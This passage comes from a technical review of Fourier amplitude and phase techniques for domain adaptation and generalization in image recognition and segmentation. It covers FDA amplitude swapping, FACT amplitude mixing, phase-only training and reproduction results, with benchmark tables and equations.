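| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

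The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. Better training removed much of that dependence without a change of architecture, and the plain ViT depended on each feature about as much as the well-trained ResNet-50 did. For ordinary photographs, these results count against the strong claim that CNNs rely mainly on texture, and so against using texture bias as evidence that they rely on amplitude.

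These results are less decisive than the paper's title suggests. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, and shuffling creates artificial borders between the pieces. Most of the photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues object that the method does not fully account for low-level texture. Neither smoothing nor shuffling corresponds neatly to the split between amplitude and phase, since shuffling alters both.

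The results also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical, aerial and satellite images as well as photographs. Removing colour did the most harm on most of the medical datasets, and reducing texture did more harm on aerial and satellite images than on photographs or medical images. Amplitude swaps alter both colour and texture. In these fields, amplitude may carry real evidence about the class, so augmentation that trains a network to ignore it could lower accuracy.

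Reducing a network's use of texture does not necessarily make it better at recognising shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both, so guessing among the nine categories would score about 1%. A ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images scored 23.61%, and a SigLIP model with the same architecture, trained on images and text, scored 77.78%, although their ImageNet accuracy was nearly equal. Training on restyled images raised a network's shape score on the cue-conflict test but had little or no effect on this one. Networks with high scores also depended more on phase. Performance on this test seems to depend more on what a network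 learns from its training data and objective than on whether it learns to ignore texture.

### Recognition from phase alone

Xu and colleagues tested whether phase is enough by training networks on original, phase-only and amplitude-only images from PACS, without the usual ImageNet pretraining. They trained one network on each version of each of the four domains and tested every network on all four domains. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from training on phase-only images instead of the originals.

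| Trained on | Tested on photo | Tested on art | Tested on cartoon | Tested on sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | −4.7 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Art | −5.4 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +15.9 |
| Cartoon | −11.5 | +0.3 | −4.1 | +18.6 |
| Sketch | +10.7 | +14.6 | +21.3 | −1.1 |

Phase-only training raised accuracy in 11 of the 16 pairs, including 10 of the 12 in which the test domain was new. Amplitude-only training lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 pairs and raised it by only 1.36 points in the other, from cartoon to sketch.

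The tests within a single domain show most directly whether phase is enough, because they involve no domain shift. In these tests, training on phase alone lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, while training on amplitude alone lowered it by 14 to 22. Phase evidently carries most of what these networks need. Amplitude probably carries some useful information too. Xu and colleagues list only the changes in accuracy, but a network that lost 14 points would still be well above chance unless its original accuracy was very poor. Their conclusion that amplitude has hardly any meaningful content therefore seems too strong.

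The gains on new domains depend heavily on the sketches. The six cross-domain pairs that involve sketches show an average gain of 13.9 points, while the other six show an average loss of 0.6. A likely reason is that whitening makes a phase-only photograph resemble a sketch. Xu and colleagues compared phase-only images with the output of two standard edge detectors, Laplacian and Sobel, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images are identical up to a positive scale factor. The phase-only images had a similarity of 0.914 to the Laplacian output and 0.790 to the Sobel output, and the two detectors' outputs had a similarity of 0.873 to each other.

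The match with the Laplacian arises because, like whitening, it strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones, only more steeply. It measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbours, which multiplies the amplitude of a wave by roughly the square of its frequency and leaves the phase unchanged, apart from reversing the sign of the whole image. Xu and colleagues do not make clear whether they also converted the test images. If they did, part of the gain came from making photographs, paintings and sketches look more alike before the network received them, which an edge detector might also have done.

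Phase-only training did worst when networks trained on art or cartoons had to classify photographs. Xu and colleagues suspect that classifying photographs requires some amplitude information, so their method, amplitude mix, varies the amplitudes instead of discarding them.

Phase may matter more inside a network than in the image it receives. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) swapped the phases of two images' hidden activations partway through a network and recorded which image's class the network predicted. After a swap in the last block, the network predicted the class of the image that supplied the phase 91% of the time in a ViT, 88% in ResNet-50, 76% in PRISM2D and 75% in GFNet. PRISM2D and GFNet, which have built-in Fourier transforms, predicted that class only about 14% of the time when the phases were swapped in the raw pixels instead. Replacing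 each image's hidden magnitudes with an average over many images barely changed accuracy, except in ResNet-50, where accuracy fell almost to chance.

"Phase" has several meanings in this experiment, as Yıldırım acknowledges. In PRISM2D it is the angle of a complex activation, but in the ViT and ResNet-50 it is the sign of each activation. ResNet-50 sets negative activations to zero at the end of each block, so their signs are available only immediately before that step. The findings suggest that networks encode an object's identity in the sign or angle of their activations. They do not show that a network can recognise a photograph from its Fourier phase alone, and the 14% figure suggests that it often can't, at least when the amplitudes come from another picture.

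### Stability across domains

Xu and colleagues' training test gives some support to the claim that phase is stable. Phase-only training narrowed the accuracy gap between the training domain and the new domain in 10 of the 12 cross-domain pairs. The exceptions were again art to photo and cartoon to photo.

Saito and Hotta (2025), in *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information*, measured stability directly and got the opposite answer. They took 300 images each from GTA5 and ImageNet and passed all 600 through a pretrained vision transformer whose weights they kept fixed. The transformer turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists indicates how different the images are to the transformer. For each image, they found the nearest of the other 599 and checked which dataset it came from. Domain independence is the share of images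 whose nearest neighbour came from the other dataset:

$$DI=\frac{M}{M+N},$$

where $M$ counts neighbours from the other dataset and $N$ counts neighbours from the same one. If the two datasets were thoroughly mixed, DI would be about 0.5. If they formed separate clusters, it would be close to 0.

Amplitude-only images scored 0.19 (about 114 of 600 images) and phase-only images scored 0.10 (about 60). By this measure, phase is more domain-specific than amplitude. The gap is probably too large to be sampling noise, but other explanations are possible.

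The transformer was trained on natural images, and neither kind of input looks like one. An amplitude-only image is a bright patch on a dark background, whatever the original showed. If the transformer extracts little from such images, their nearest neighbours become partly arbitrary and DI moves towards 0.5. A higher DI can therefore result from lost information rather than from the remaining information being common to both domains.

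The two datasets also differ in subject matter, since GTA5 consists of street scenes and ImageNet covers many kinds of objects. A phase-only image of a street still shows the street's outlines, so its nearest neighbour is likely to be another street. That would lower DI even if phase carried no trace of the game's graphics. A fairer comparison would use the same scenes in two styles.

Saito and Hotta's second piece of evidence comes from training a segmentation network on GTA5 and testing it on three sets of real street scenes. Their filter, which weakens low frequencies, gave an average mIoU of 65.57% when they applied it to both amplitude and phase and 64.97% when they applied it to amplitude alone. The difference is small, and the amplitude-only version did slightly better on one test set.

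There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that phase is strictly stable across domains. Suppose an artist replaces the boundary between a dark horse and a bright sky with a thin pencil line. A thin line is the derivative of a step in brightness, and taking a derivative shifts the phase of every wave by 90°. The phases still encode the outline's location, but their values change.

Developers of new methods disagree about how to treat phase. *FOUND* (2025), an object detection method, changes only the amplitude, still on the hypothesis that phase is relatively stable across domains. *PhaseAT* (2026), a medical imaging method, keeps the amplitude and perturbs the phase during training, which would have little point if phase never varied between hospitals' scans.

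## Swapping low-frequency amplitudes to match a known target domain

If domains differ mainly in amplitude, the most direct remedy is to give the training images the target domain's amplitudes. Yang and Soatto did this in 2020 with Fourier Domain Adaptation (FDA). At the time, many of the leading methods for adapting a network from video-game frames to real street photographs used adversarial training, which is difficult to keep stable. Typically, one network redraws game frames as photographs while a second learns to distinguish the redrawn frames from real photographs. FDA replaces the redrawing with a Fourier transform and its inverse, which need no training.

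### The swap step by step

FDA prepares each training image in five steps:

1. Pick a labelled source image $x^s$ and an unlabelled target image $x^t$ at random.
2. Compute the amplitude and phase of every colour channel of both images.
3. Inside a window around the zero frequency, replace the source amplitudes with the target amplitudes.
4. Combine the edited amplitudes with the source phase and apply the inverse DFT.
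5. Train the segmentation network on the resulting image, using the source image's labels.

As a formula, the altered image is

$$x^{s\to t}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[M_\beta\,\mathcal{A}(x^t)+(1-M_\beta)\,\mathcal{A}(x^s)\big]\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(x^s)}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse DFT. The mask $M_\beta(u,v)$ equals 1 where $|u|\le\beta H$ and $|v|\le\beta W$, and 0 everywhere else. Because all the phase comes from the source image, the cars and pedestrians should stay where the labels place them. Segmentation depends on this more than classification does, since an edge that moves by a few pixels makes the labels of those pixels wrong.

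Yang and Soatto swap amplitudes while pixel values still run from 0 to 255, and only then subtract the dataset's average colour, as is usual before training. They give numerical stability as the reason, but the order also affects the brightness of the result. If the average were subtracted first, a dark image would have a negative zero-frequency term. Its amplitude would lose the sign, so a bright source image that received it would stay brighter than average.

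### Choosing β

Yang and Soatto treat β = 0 as no window, which leaves the source image unchanged. The smallest window that has any effect contains only the zero-frequency term, so swapping it changes only the source image's mean colour to match the target's. Larger windows also transfer broad patterns of light and shade, and eventually texture.

A wave at the edge of the window repeats $\beta H$ times over $H$ pixels, so each repeat is $1/\beta$ pixels long. For the 1024×512 images that Yang and Soatto use, the formula gives these windows:

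| β | Shortest vertical or horizontal wave altered | Share of amplitudes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100 pixels | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 20 pixels | 1% |
| 0.09 | 11 pixels | 3.3% |
| 0.15 | 7 pixels | 9% |

Yang and Soatto are only partly right to say that β, being a proportion, can be chosen without regard to image size or resolution. If the same scene is stored at twice the resolution, a 100-pixel wave covers half as much of it, so the same β alters finer details.

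As β grows, the image looks more like the target but also develops visible artifacts, probably because waves that used to cancel no longer do. In a game frame, a sky is flat because many waves add up to a constant there, as the two waves of the row [0, 4, 0, 0] did at its dark pixels. Changing the amplitudes leaves ripples. Yang and Soatto increased β until the artifacts became obvious, and they keep it at or below 0.15.

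### The rest of the recipe

The network trains on the altered game frames with cross-entropy, the standard loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class of a pixel a low probability. Yang and Soatto add a penalty computed on the unlabelled photographs. At each pixel the network outputs a probability for every class, and the entropy $E$ of these probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. The penalty is

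$$\rho(E)=(E^2+0.001^2)^{\eta},\qquad \eta=2.$$

With this value of η, doubling the entropy multiplies the penalty by about 16, so the least certain pixels dominate. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.005 times the penalty. The penalty discourages the network from drawing a boundary between classes through a dense cluster of target pixels.

Yang and Soatto train three networks separately, with β of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, and average their predicted probabilities on each photograph. The most probable class at each pixel becomes a pseudo-label, which the next round of training treats as correct. To limit mistakes, they keep a prediction only if its confidence is above 0.9 or in the top 66% for its class. They then train the three networks again on both the altered game frames and the pseudo-labelled photographs, and repeat this once.

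The table gives mIoU from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The networks use the DeepLabV2 design with ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50.

| Training stage | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.09 | Three networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 44.61 | 44.6 | 45.01 | 46.77 |
| One round of pseudo-labels | 47.03 | 46.8 | 46.71 | 48.14 |
| Two rounds of pseudo-labels | 48.77 | 47.86 | 47.03 | 50.45 |

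Averaging helps because the networks are good at different classes. In the first round, the best per-class scores were split evenly among the three networks. Without averaging, a network with β = 0.09 trained on its own pseudo-labels improved only from 45.01 to 45.42.

The largest window gave the best network in the first round and the worst in the last. Yang and Soatto conjecture that a large β makes the altered frames more varied, so they cover more of the target domain, but that the artifacts become a source of bias once pseudo-labels provide a closer match. The differences are small and could be due to chance. In the last round, the network with β = 0.05 scored 20.8 on trains and the one with β = 0.09 scored 7.0. Averaged over 19 classes, that difference accounts for 0.7 of the 0.8 points between them.

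The final score was 50.45, compared with 48.5 for BDL, the best earlier method in the comparison, which alternates between training a translation network and a segmentation network. Reaching 50.45 requires running three networks on every photograph and averaging their outputs. The best single network scored 48.77, so most of the lead over BDL comes from averaging.

FDA also beat BDL when adapting from SYNTHIA, a set of 9,400 rendered street scenes, to Cityscapes, with an mIoU of 52.5 over 13 classes against BDL's 51.4. But FDA did much worse on some of the classes that fill most of a street photograph, scoring 61.7 against 79.2 for vegetation and 73.2 against 80.3 for buildings. It made up for this on traffic signs, motorcycles and other small objects, because mIoU gives every class equal weight.

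### How much the swap contributes

Yang and Soatto's baseline is a network trained only on unaltered source images, but they do not list its score. Other papers report scores for the same design: 36.6 in *Phase Consistent Ecological Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Lao and colleagues, 2020), 37.1 in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) and 38.6 in *Pulling Target to Source* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023).

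With β = 0.09 and no entropy penalty, the swap alone reached 44.64. This is roughly 6 to 8 points above a source-only network, a little more than half of the total improvement to 50.45. The estimate is rough because the baselines come from other groups' training code.

Yang and Soatto's main adversarial comparison is CyCADA, which trains networks to translate images in both directions and also aligns the features inside the segmentation network. They list CyCADA at 42.7 and report a 4.54% relative improvement from the swap, or 1.9 points. Yang, Lao and colleagues retrained CyCADA with tuned settings and got 43.5, which reduces the difference to 1.1 points.

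The network with β = 0.01 scored 44.61 with the entropy penalty, about the same as the others, although the swap replaced only 0.04% of each image's amplitudes. Almost all of the benefit must come from colour and very broad lighting. Matching the mean and contrast of each colour channel might have done nearly as well, but Yang and Soatto did not test this. Their results are good evidence that differences in lighting and colour hurt segmentation networks, but weaker evidence that the Fourier transform is needed to correct them.

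### The 2021 reproduction

In *Reproducibility of "FDA"*, Issar, Mali and colleagues (2021) retrained the networks using the original code and scored both the final checkpoint (the network as saved at the end of training) and the best one.

| Stage | Yang and Soatto | Issar and colleagues, final checkpoint | Issar and colleagues, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only, β = 0.09 | 44.64 | 42.62 | 42.62 |
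| Three networks averaged, first round | 46.77 | 44.41 | 45.89 |
| Averaged, one round of pseudo-labels | 48.14 | 45.38 | 47.97 |
| Averaged, two rounds of pseudo-labels | 50.45 | 46.14 | 47.42 |

The final checkpoints are the fairer test, because choosing the best one requires labelled target images.

The swap still beat every source-only baseline by at least 4 points, but it no longer beat CyCADA, scoring 42.62 against the 42.7 that Yang and Soatto list for that method. The second round of pseudo-labels added 2.3 points in the original but only 0.8 with the final checkpoints, and it lowered the score with the best checkpoints.

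Issar and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to random cropping with an unknown seed and to interruptions that lost the optimizer's state. Each ResNet-101 network took about 60 hours to train. The "train" class again had a large effect. It scored 0.12 instead of 16.87 in their class-by-class comparison, which alone lowers the mean by 0.9 points.

Issar and colleagues describe FDA as robust to the choice of β, with differences of no more than 1.5 points, but their own results include differences of up to 2.6 points between the best checkpoints in the first round. Even so, no value of β was consistently best. With the final checkpoints, β = 0.01 was the best in the first round, where Yang and Soatto had found β = 0.09 slightly ahead, and β = 0.09 was again the worst after the last round. Issar and colleagues did not test the SYNTHIA results because they ran out of time and computing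 power.

### Keeping phase in a learned translator

Yang, Lao and colleagues worked at the same time as Yang and Soatto, with two researchers in common. They kept the learned translation network and used phase to control what it may change. They started from CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn game frames into photographs and another to turn them back. A translation meets CycleGAN's consistency requirement if the round trip returns the original frame. But the requirement can still be met if the first network turns every building into trees and the second turns the trees back into buildings. Yang, Lao and colleagues show examples in which the sky becomes trees and a cloud becomes a mountain.

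They add a loss that compares the transform of an image $x$ with that of its translation $T(x)$ at every frequency:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ph}=-\sum_{u,v}\cos\big(\mathcal{P}_{x}(u,v)-\mathcal{P}_{T(x)}(u,v)\big).$$

Each term is −1 when the two phases agree and +1 when they are opposite. The translator can change the amplitudes freely at all frequencies, but the loss increases when it shifts waves away from their source phases. An amplitude swap keeps every source phase exactly, whereas this loss only encourages the translator to do so. The loss also weights every frequency equally, so a mismatch in a wave too faint to notice adds as much as the same mismatch in a wave that outlines a building. Computing the loss takes less than a millisecond per image.

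A segmentation network trained on these translations scored 45.3 from GTA5 to Cityscapes, against 43.5 for the retrained CyCADA. CyCADA also translates images with a cycle constraint but uses a segmentation network to check their meaning, so this is a fairly direct comparison between two ways of preserving content. The phase loss scored slightly higher and required much less computation, but it was only 0.7 points ahead of Yang and Soatto's swap, which doesn't require training a translator. Adding pseudo-labels and a learned penalty for implausible segment shapes raised the score to 50.5, almost the same as Yang and Soatto's result with averaging.

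### Editing amplitudes inside the network

In *Amplitude Spectrum Transformation for Open Compound Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation*, Kundu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) edit the amplitudes of a network's internal feature maps instead of those of the image. They consider a harder version of the task, in which the unlabelled target photographs mix rainy, snowy and cloudy scenes without weather labels. The test also includes overcast scenes, which are absent from training.

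They first measured how accurately a classifier could identify an image's domain from each layer's features. Accuracy rose towards the output, so the deeper layers held more information about the domain. Accuracy was higher still when the classifier used a compressed code of the features' amplitude spectra.

Their method, Amplitude Spectrum Transformation (AST), builds on this code. At a chosen layer, it computes the DFT of each feature map and sets the phase aside. A small network compresses the amplitudes into a short code, and another rebuilds the amplitudes from the code. The inverse DFT then combines them with the original phase. Kundu and colleagues train this pair of networks to reproduce the original features, and afterwards use it in two ways:

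- At one deep layer, they replace the code of a source image with that of a target image, and the reverse. This is the counterpart of the swap in FDA. They pair each target image with the source image whose code differs most from its own.
- At a later layer, they replace the code of every image with the same average code, which removes much of what distinguishes the domains.

They train on the source images with the ordinary loss and on the target images with pseudo-labels. They keep a pseudo-label only where the network predicts the same class with and without the exchanged code.

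With the older VGG16 backbone, AST averaged 35.7 mIoU from GTA5 to the mixed-weather photographs, compared with 32.3 for the best earlier method and 26.4 for a source-only network. The exchange alone scored 29.8 and the averaging alone 28.6, so the two steps worked better together. Using random pairs lowered the full method's score to 31.6. On Cityscapes, which the networks had not trained on in this experiment, AST scored 32.6 and the source-only network 19.3.

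These results support editing deep features, but Kundu and colleagues did not compare AST with an amplitude swap on the input image under the same conditions. They also found that applying either edit at an early layer lowered segmentation accuracy, and they infer that the amplitudes there still carry information about the objects. Keeping phase therefore does not guarantee that the content survives, either inside a network or in an image.

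### The swap on stronger networks

Later methods have surpassed the scores above. By 2023 MIC had reached 75.9 from GTA5 to Cityscapes, using a transformer and masking parts of the target photographs during training. *AFRDA* (2025) improved on MIC by about one point, to 76.60, and *Rein++* (2025) reached 78.2. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) reached 79.8 with DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on a vast collection of unlabelled images. The same network scored 71.8 when trained on labelled game frames without adaptation, more than 20 points above the full FDA recipe. It scored 85.0 when trained with Cityscapes labels, so adaptation closed about 60% of the gap between 71.8 and 85.0.

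*Rein++* and *VFM-UDA++* train with masked images, pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the network, and composites that paste parts of one domain's images into the other's. Neither uses a Fourier swap. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds 1.3 points to strong baselines by using two large pretrained models to clean up pseudo-labels and stabilise features.

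Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the swap would still help. They added it to DAFormer, a 2022 transformer-based method that already trains on pseudo-labelled target photographs, and compared it with other ways of altering the source images. They also tried each alteration with an extra loss that pulls an altered image's features towards those of the same class in unaltered source images. They averaged the scores over three training runs.

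| Alteration of source images | Training on altered images | Original images plus feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | – |
| FDA swap | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| Random colour changes | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| Blur | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| CyCADA | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| A newer learned translator | 69.3 | 70.7 |

Using the swap as FDA does added only 0.5 points, no more than the typical variation between runs, whereas it added 6 points or more on the older networks. This is probably because better pretraining and pseudo-labels already make a network robust to most differences in colour and lighting, leaving little for the swap to correct.

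The swap was more useful for feature matching, adding 1.7 points. But blur added 1.2 points without using the target domain. Much of the swap's gain therefore comes from comparing two versions of an image rather than from imitating the target. Using the swap to alter images, the full method of Wang and colleagues raised MIC from 75.9 to 76.7.

Researchers still use the swap when they want a simple baseline or a method that takes little compute. *GTPBD* (2025), a dataset of terraced farmland, includes FDA among its adaptation methods, and *Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Semantic Segmentation for Pulmonary Embolism Detection* (2026) applies the swap to lung scans. *HOT* (2026) uses it on videos from which a network estimates a person's pulse, on the reasoning that differences between cameras and lighting lie mostly in the low-frequency amplitudes. This is risky because the pulse appears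 as a faint, regular change in skin colour, and some of that change also lies in the low-frequency amplitudes. Swapping each frame separately could overwrite it.

*ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images of cities, includes a baseline that adds the swap to a detection network. The baseline takes amplitudes from up to 100 unlabelled images of the test city and swaps a window of only 6×6 entries in each colour channel. An even-sized window cannot be symmetric around the zero frequency, so some entries receive a new amplitude while their partners at the opposite frequencies keep the old one. The inverse DFT then has a small imaginary part, which the code discards. This gives each mismatched pair the average of the two images' amplitudes.

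## Mixing amplitudes when the target domain is unknown

Domain generalization has no target images to take new amplitudes from, so Xu and colleagues take them from other training images. Their method, the Fourier Augmented Co-Teacher (FACT), combines an augmentation called amplitude mix with a second network that helps train the first.

### Averaging two spectra

Amplitude mix alters a training image $x$ in five steps:

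1. Pick a donor image $x'$ at random from the whole training set. It can belong to any class and any source domain.
2. Compute the amplitude and phase of every colour channel of both images.
3. Draw a weight λ uniformly between 0 and η, a maximum strength that the trainer sets.
4. At every frequency, average the two amplitudes, giving the donor the weight λ and the original the weight $1-\lambda$.
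5. Combine the averaged amplitudes with the phase of $x$, apply the inverse DFT, and keep the label of $x$.

As a formula, the altered image is

$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{A}(x')\big]\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(x)}\Big),\qquad \lambda\sim U(0,\eta).$$

Every amplitude moves the same fraction of the way towards the donor's, because the mixing isn't limited to a low-frequency window. Xu and colleagues also mix in the other direction, moving the amplitudes of $x'$ towards those of $x$. They train on both originals and both altered images, so a batch of 16 becomes 64.

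The exponent in their paper has a minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint. With the transform they define, the spectrum of $x$ is $\mathcal{A}(x)\,e^{+j\mathcal{P}(x)}$, and reversing the sign of every phase rotates the image by 180°. The row [0, 4, 0, 0] from the four-pixel example would become [0, 0, 0, 4] even with λ = 0, which should leave it unchanged.

### A blend of pixels

Amplitude mix is simpler than it looks. The inverse DFT is linear and both terms in the average have the same phase, so the formula splits into two parts:

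$$\hat{x}=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,x^{\text{swap}},\qquad x^{\text{swap}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}(x')\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(x)}\big).$$

The altered image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the original and its fully swapped version. In the four-pixel example, the half-mixed row [1, 3.5, 1, 0.5] uses λ = 0.5.

Any damage from a full swap therefore also appears in the mix, but fainter. If the photograph of a dog takes amplitudes from the tiled floor with λ = 0.3, the mix shows the dog at 70% strength with the eight strips over it at 30%. Even at the strongest setting, η = 1, λ averages 0.5, so the mix keeps the original picture at half strength on average.

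The idea of averaging comes from mixup, an older augmentation that blends two whole images, $(1-\lambda)x+\lambda x'$, and their labels in the same proportion. A half-and-half mixup of a horse and a house shows both, each half transparent, and is labeled half "horse" and half "house". Amplitude mix does not use the phase of the house, so the outline of the house should not appear and the label remains "horse".

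For the two four-pixel rows, mixup with λ = 0.5 gives [1.5, 3, 0.5, 1]. Mixup averages the complex coefficients of the two spectra, which changes the phases as well as the amplitudes. At frequency 1 the coefficients are $-4j$ and $2$. Their average, $1-2j$, has a phase of −63° and an amplitude of only about 2.2, because the two waves are out of step and partly cancel. Amplitude mix averages the amplitudes 4 and 2 to get 3, and keeps the first row's phase of −90°.

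### The teacher network

Training on $\hat{x}$ with the label of $x$ already teaches a network to predict the same class for both images. The second part of FACT also trains the network to give both images similar probabilities for the other classes. Without this, a network might learn from the original images that horses look more like giraffes than like houses, but learn something different from the altered images.

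To prevent this, Xu and colleagues keep a second copy of the network, the teacher. After each training step, they update its weights from those of the network in training, the student:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}},\qquad m=0.9995.$$

The teacher is thus a running average of the student over roughly the last 2,000 steps, which makes its predictions steadier. Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the class probabilities from the student and the teacher. The complete loss is

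$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{cls}(x)+\mathcal{L}_{cls}(\hat{x})+w\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s(\hat{x})\,\|\,p_t(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s(x)\,\|\,p_t(\hat{x})\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy losses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and larger the more they differ. One consistency loss compares the student's output on the altered image with the teacher's output on the original, and the other swaps the two images.

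Before computing the probabilities in the consistency losses, Xu and colleagues divide all class scores by 10. This flattens the probabilities, so the unlikely classes count for more. The division also shrinks the divergence roughly a hundredfold, which helps explain why the weight $w$ can be as large as 200 on one benchmark, although it is 2 on the other two.

### Results on three benchmarks

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on each held-out PACS domain, as a percentage averaged over three runs.

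| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.63 | 76.77 | 95.85 | 69.50 | 79.94 |
| Amplitude mix alone | 83.90 | 76.95 | 95.55 | 77.36 | 83.44 |
| Mix and consistency, no teacher | 83.71 | 77.84 | 94.73 | 78.55 | 83.71 |
| Teacher and consistency, no mix | 82.68 | 78.06 | 95.35 | 74.76 | 82.71 |
| Complete FACT | 85.37 | 78.38 | 95.15 | 79.15 | 84.51 |

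Amplitude mix alone adds 3.5 points, almost all from art and sketches. Without it, the consistency losses add 2.8 points, even though the two versions of each image then differ only in random cropping, mirroring and colour changes. Together they add 4.6 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, so their benefits partly overlap.

Accuracy on photographs fell by 0.3 points with mixing alone and by 0.7 with the complete method. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network ignores useful low-level detail in photographs, as with phase-only training. The effect on photographs depends on the network. With ResNet-50, FACT raised average accuracy from 84.08 to 88.15 but lowered photo accuracy by 0.9 points. With AlexNet, it raised average accuracy from 72.52 to 76.85 and increased photo accuracy by 1.9 points.

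The comparison with earlier methods is less clear than the one with the baseline. RSC, which during training mutes the features a network relies on most, has a published score of 85.15 with ResNet-18, higher than FACT's. Xu and colleagues got 82.40 when they ran RSC's code, and they attribute the difference to hardware.

Digits-DG is a benchmark of four digit datasets that differ in font, background and image quality. FACT raised average accuracy on it from 73.7% to 81.5%, compared with 78.1% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from house numbers (61.7% to 72.4%) and synthetic digits (78.6% to 90.3%). Xu and colleagues did not separate the effects of mixing and consistency on this benchmark.

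On Office-Home, average accuracy rose only from 64.72 to 66.56, and only with weak mixing. The next table shows how accuracy varied with η. All of these networks used the teacher and the consistency losses.

| η | PACS average | PACS photo | PACS sketch | Office-Home average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.71 | 95.35 | 74.76 | 65.81 |
| 0.2 | 82.86 | 96.33 | 75.10 | 66.56 |
| 0.4 | 83.48 | 96.23 | 76.48 | 66.20 |
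| 0.6 | 84.14 | 95.95 | 78.06 | 65.58 |
| 0.8 | 84.10 | 95.72 | 78.16 | 64.94 |
| 1.0 | 84.51 | 95.15 | 79.15 | 64.56 |

More than half of the gain on Office-Home came from the consistency losses, which alone reached 65.81. Mixing added 0.75 points at η = 0.2, but at η = 1 it reduced accuracy to slightly below the baseline. Photographs in PACS followed a similar pattern, with the best result at η = 0.2, while sketches benefited from the strongest mixing.

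The values of η in the published results, 1.0 for PACS and 0.2 for Office-Home, did best on the held-out domains. Someone training a model without target images cannot choose η this way. Xu and colleagues suggest strong mixing when the domains differ a lot and weak mixing when they are similar, but without target images, one can judge this only from the source domains, which may differ from each other less than they differ from the target.

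### What the donor contributes

Xu and colleagues also compared amplitude mix with other ways of changing the amplitudes. The table gives average accuracy on PACS with ResNet-18.

| Change to the amplitudes | Without teacher or consistency | In the complete method |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a low-frequency window | 82.34 | 82.67 |
| Swap of the whole spectrum | 82.80 | 83.39 |
| Swap at randomly chosen frequencies | 82.43 | 83.76 |
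| Every amplitude set to a constant | 82.07 | 82.74 |
| Random rescaling, best setting | 83.40 | 84.03 |
| Amplitude mix | 83.44 | 84.51 |

All six beat the baseline of 79.94. Xu and colleagues argue that the windowed swap is too weak, because the network can still overfit to the unchanged middle and high frequencies, and that the whole swap is too aggressive. The results fit this account, but the differences are small. In the first column, the whole swap is 0.64 points behind amplitude mix, and the whole swap's sketch accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.19 points. The second column gives stronger evidence, because the teacher and consistency losses reach 82.71 with no change to the amplitudes, and the windowed swap and the constant amplitudes add essentially nothing to that.

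Random rescaling uses no donor and multiplies each amplitude by $1+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise of strength σ. With σ = 0.7 and no teacher, it came within 0.04 points of amplitude mix, doing better on sketches (80.22 against 77.36) and worse on art (80.71 against 83.90). But it does not strictly preserve phase. If σ is the standard deviation, about one draw in 13 falls below −1, making the factor negative and inverting the wave.

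The donor's domain made little difference either. The complete method scored 84.31 with donors only from the image's own domain, 84.17 with donors only from other domains, and 84.51 with donors from any domain. Varying the amplitudes seems to matter more than taking them from a different style. If amplitude mix worked mainly by giving photographs the style of cartoons and paintings, donors from other domains should have helped more.

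### The argument that mixing favours phase

Xu and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for why mixing should make a network rely on phase. Suppose that a network computes a list of features $h(x)$, and that a final linear layer with weights $W$ turns them into class scores. Let $g(x)$ be a randomly altered version of $x$, and $\bar{h}$ the average of $h(g(x))$ over all alterations. Expanding the loss ℓ around $\bar{h}$ gives

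$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\ell(W^\top h(g(x)),y)\big]=\ell(W^\top\bar{h},y)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_g\big[\Delta^\top \mathbf{H}\,\Delta\big],$$

where $\Delta=W^\top(\bar{h}-h(g(x)))$ is how far the class scores stray from their average, and $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The first-order term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. For cross-entropy, $\mathbf{H}$ does not depend on the label, and the last term is never negative.

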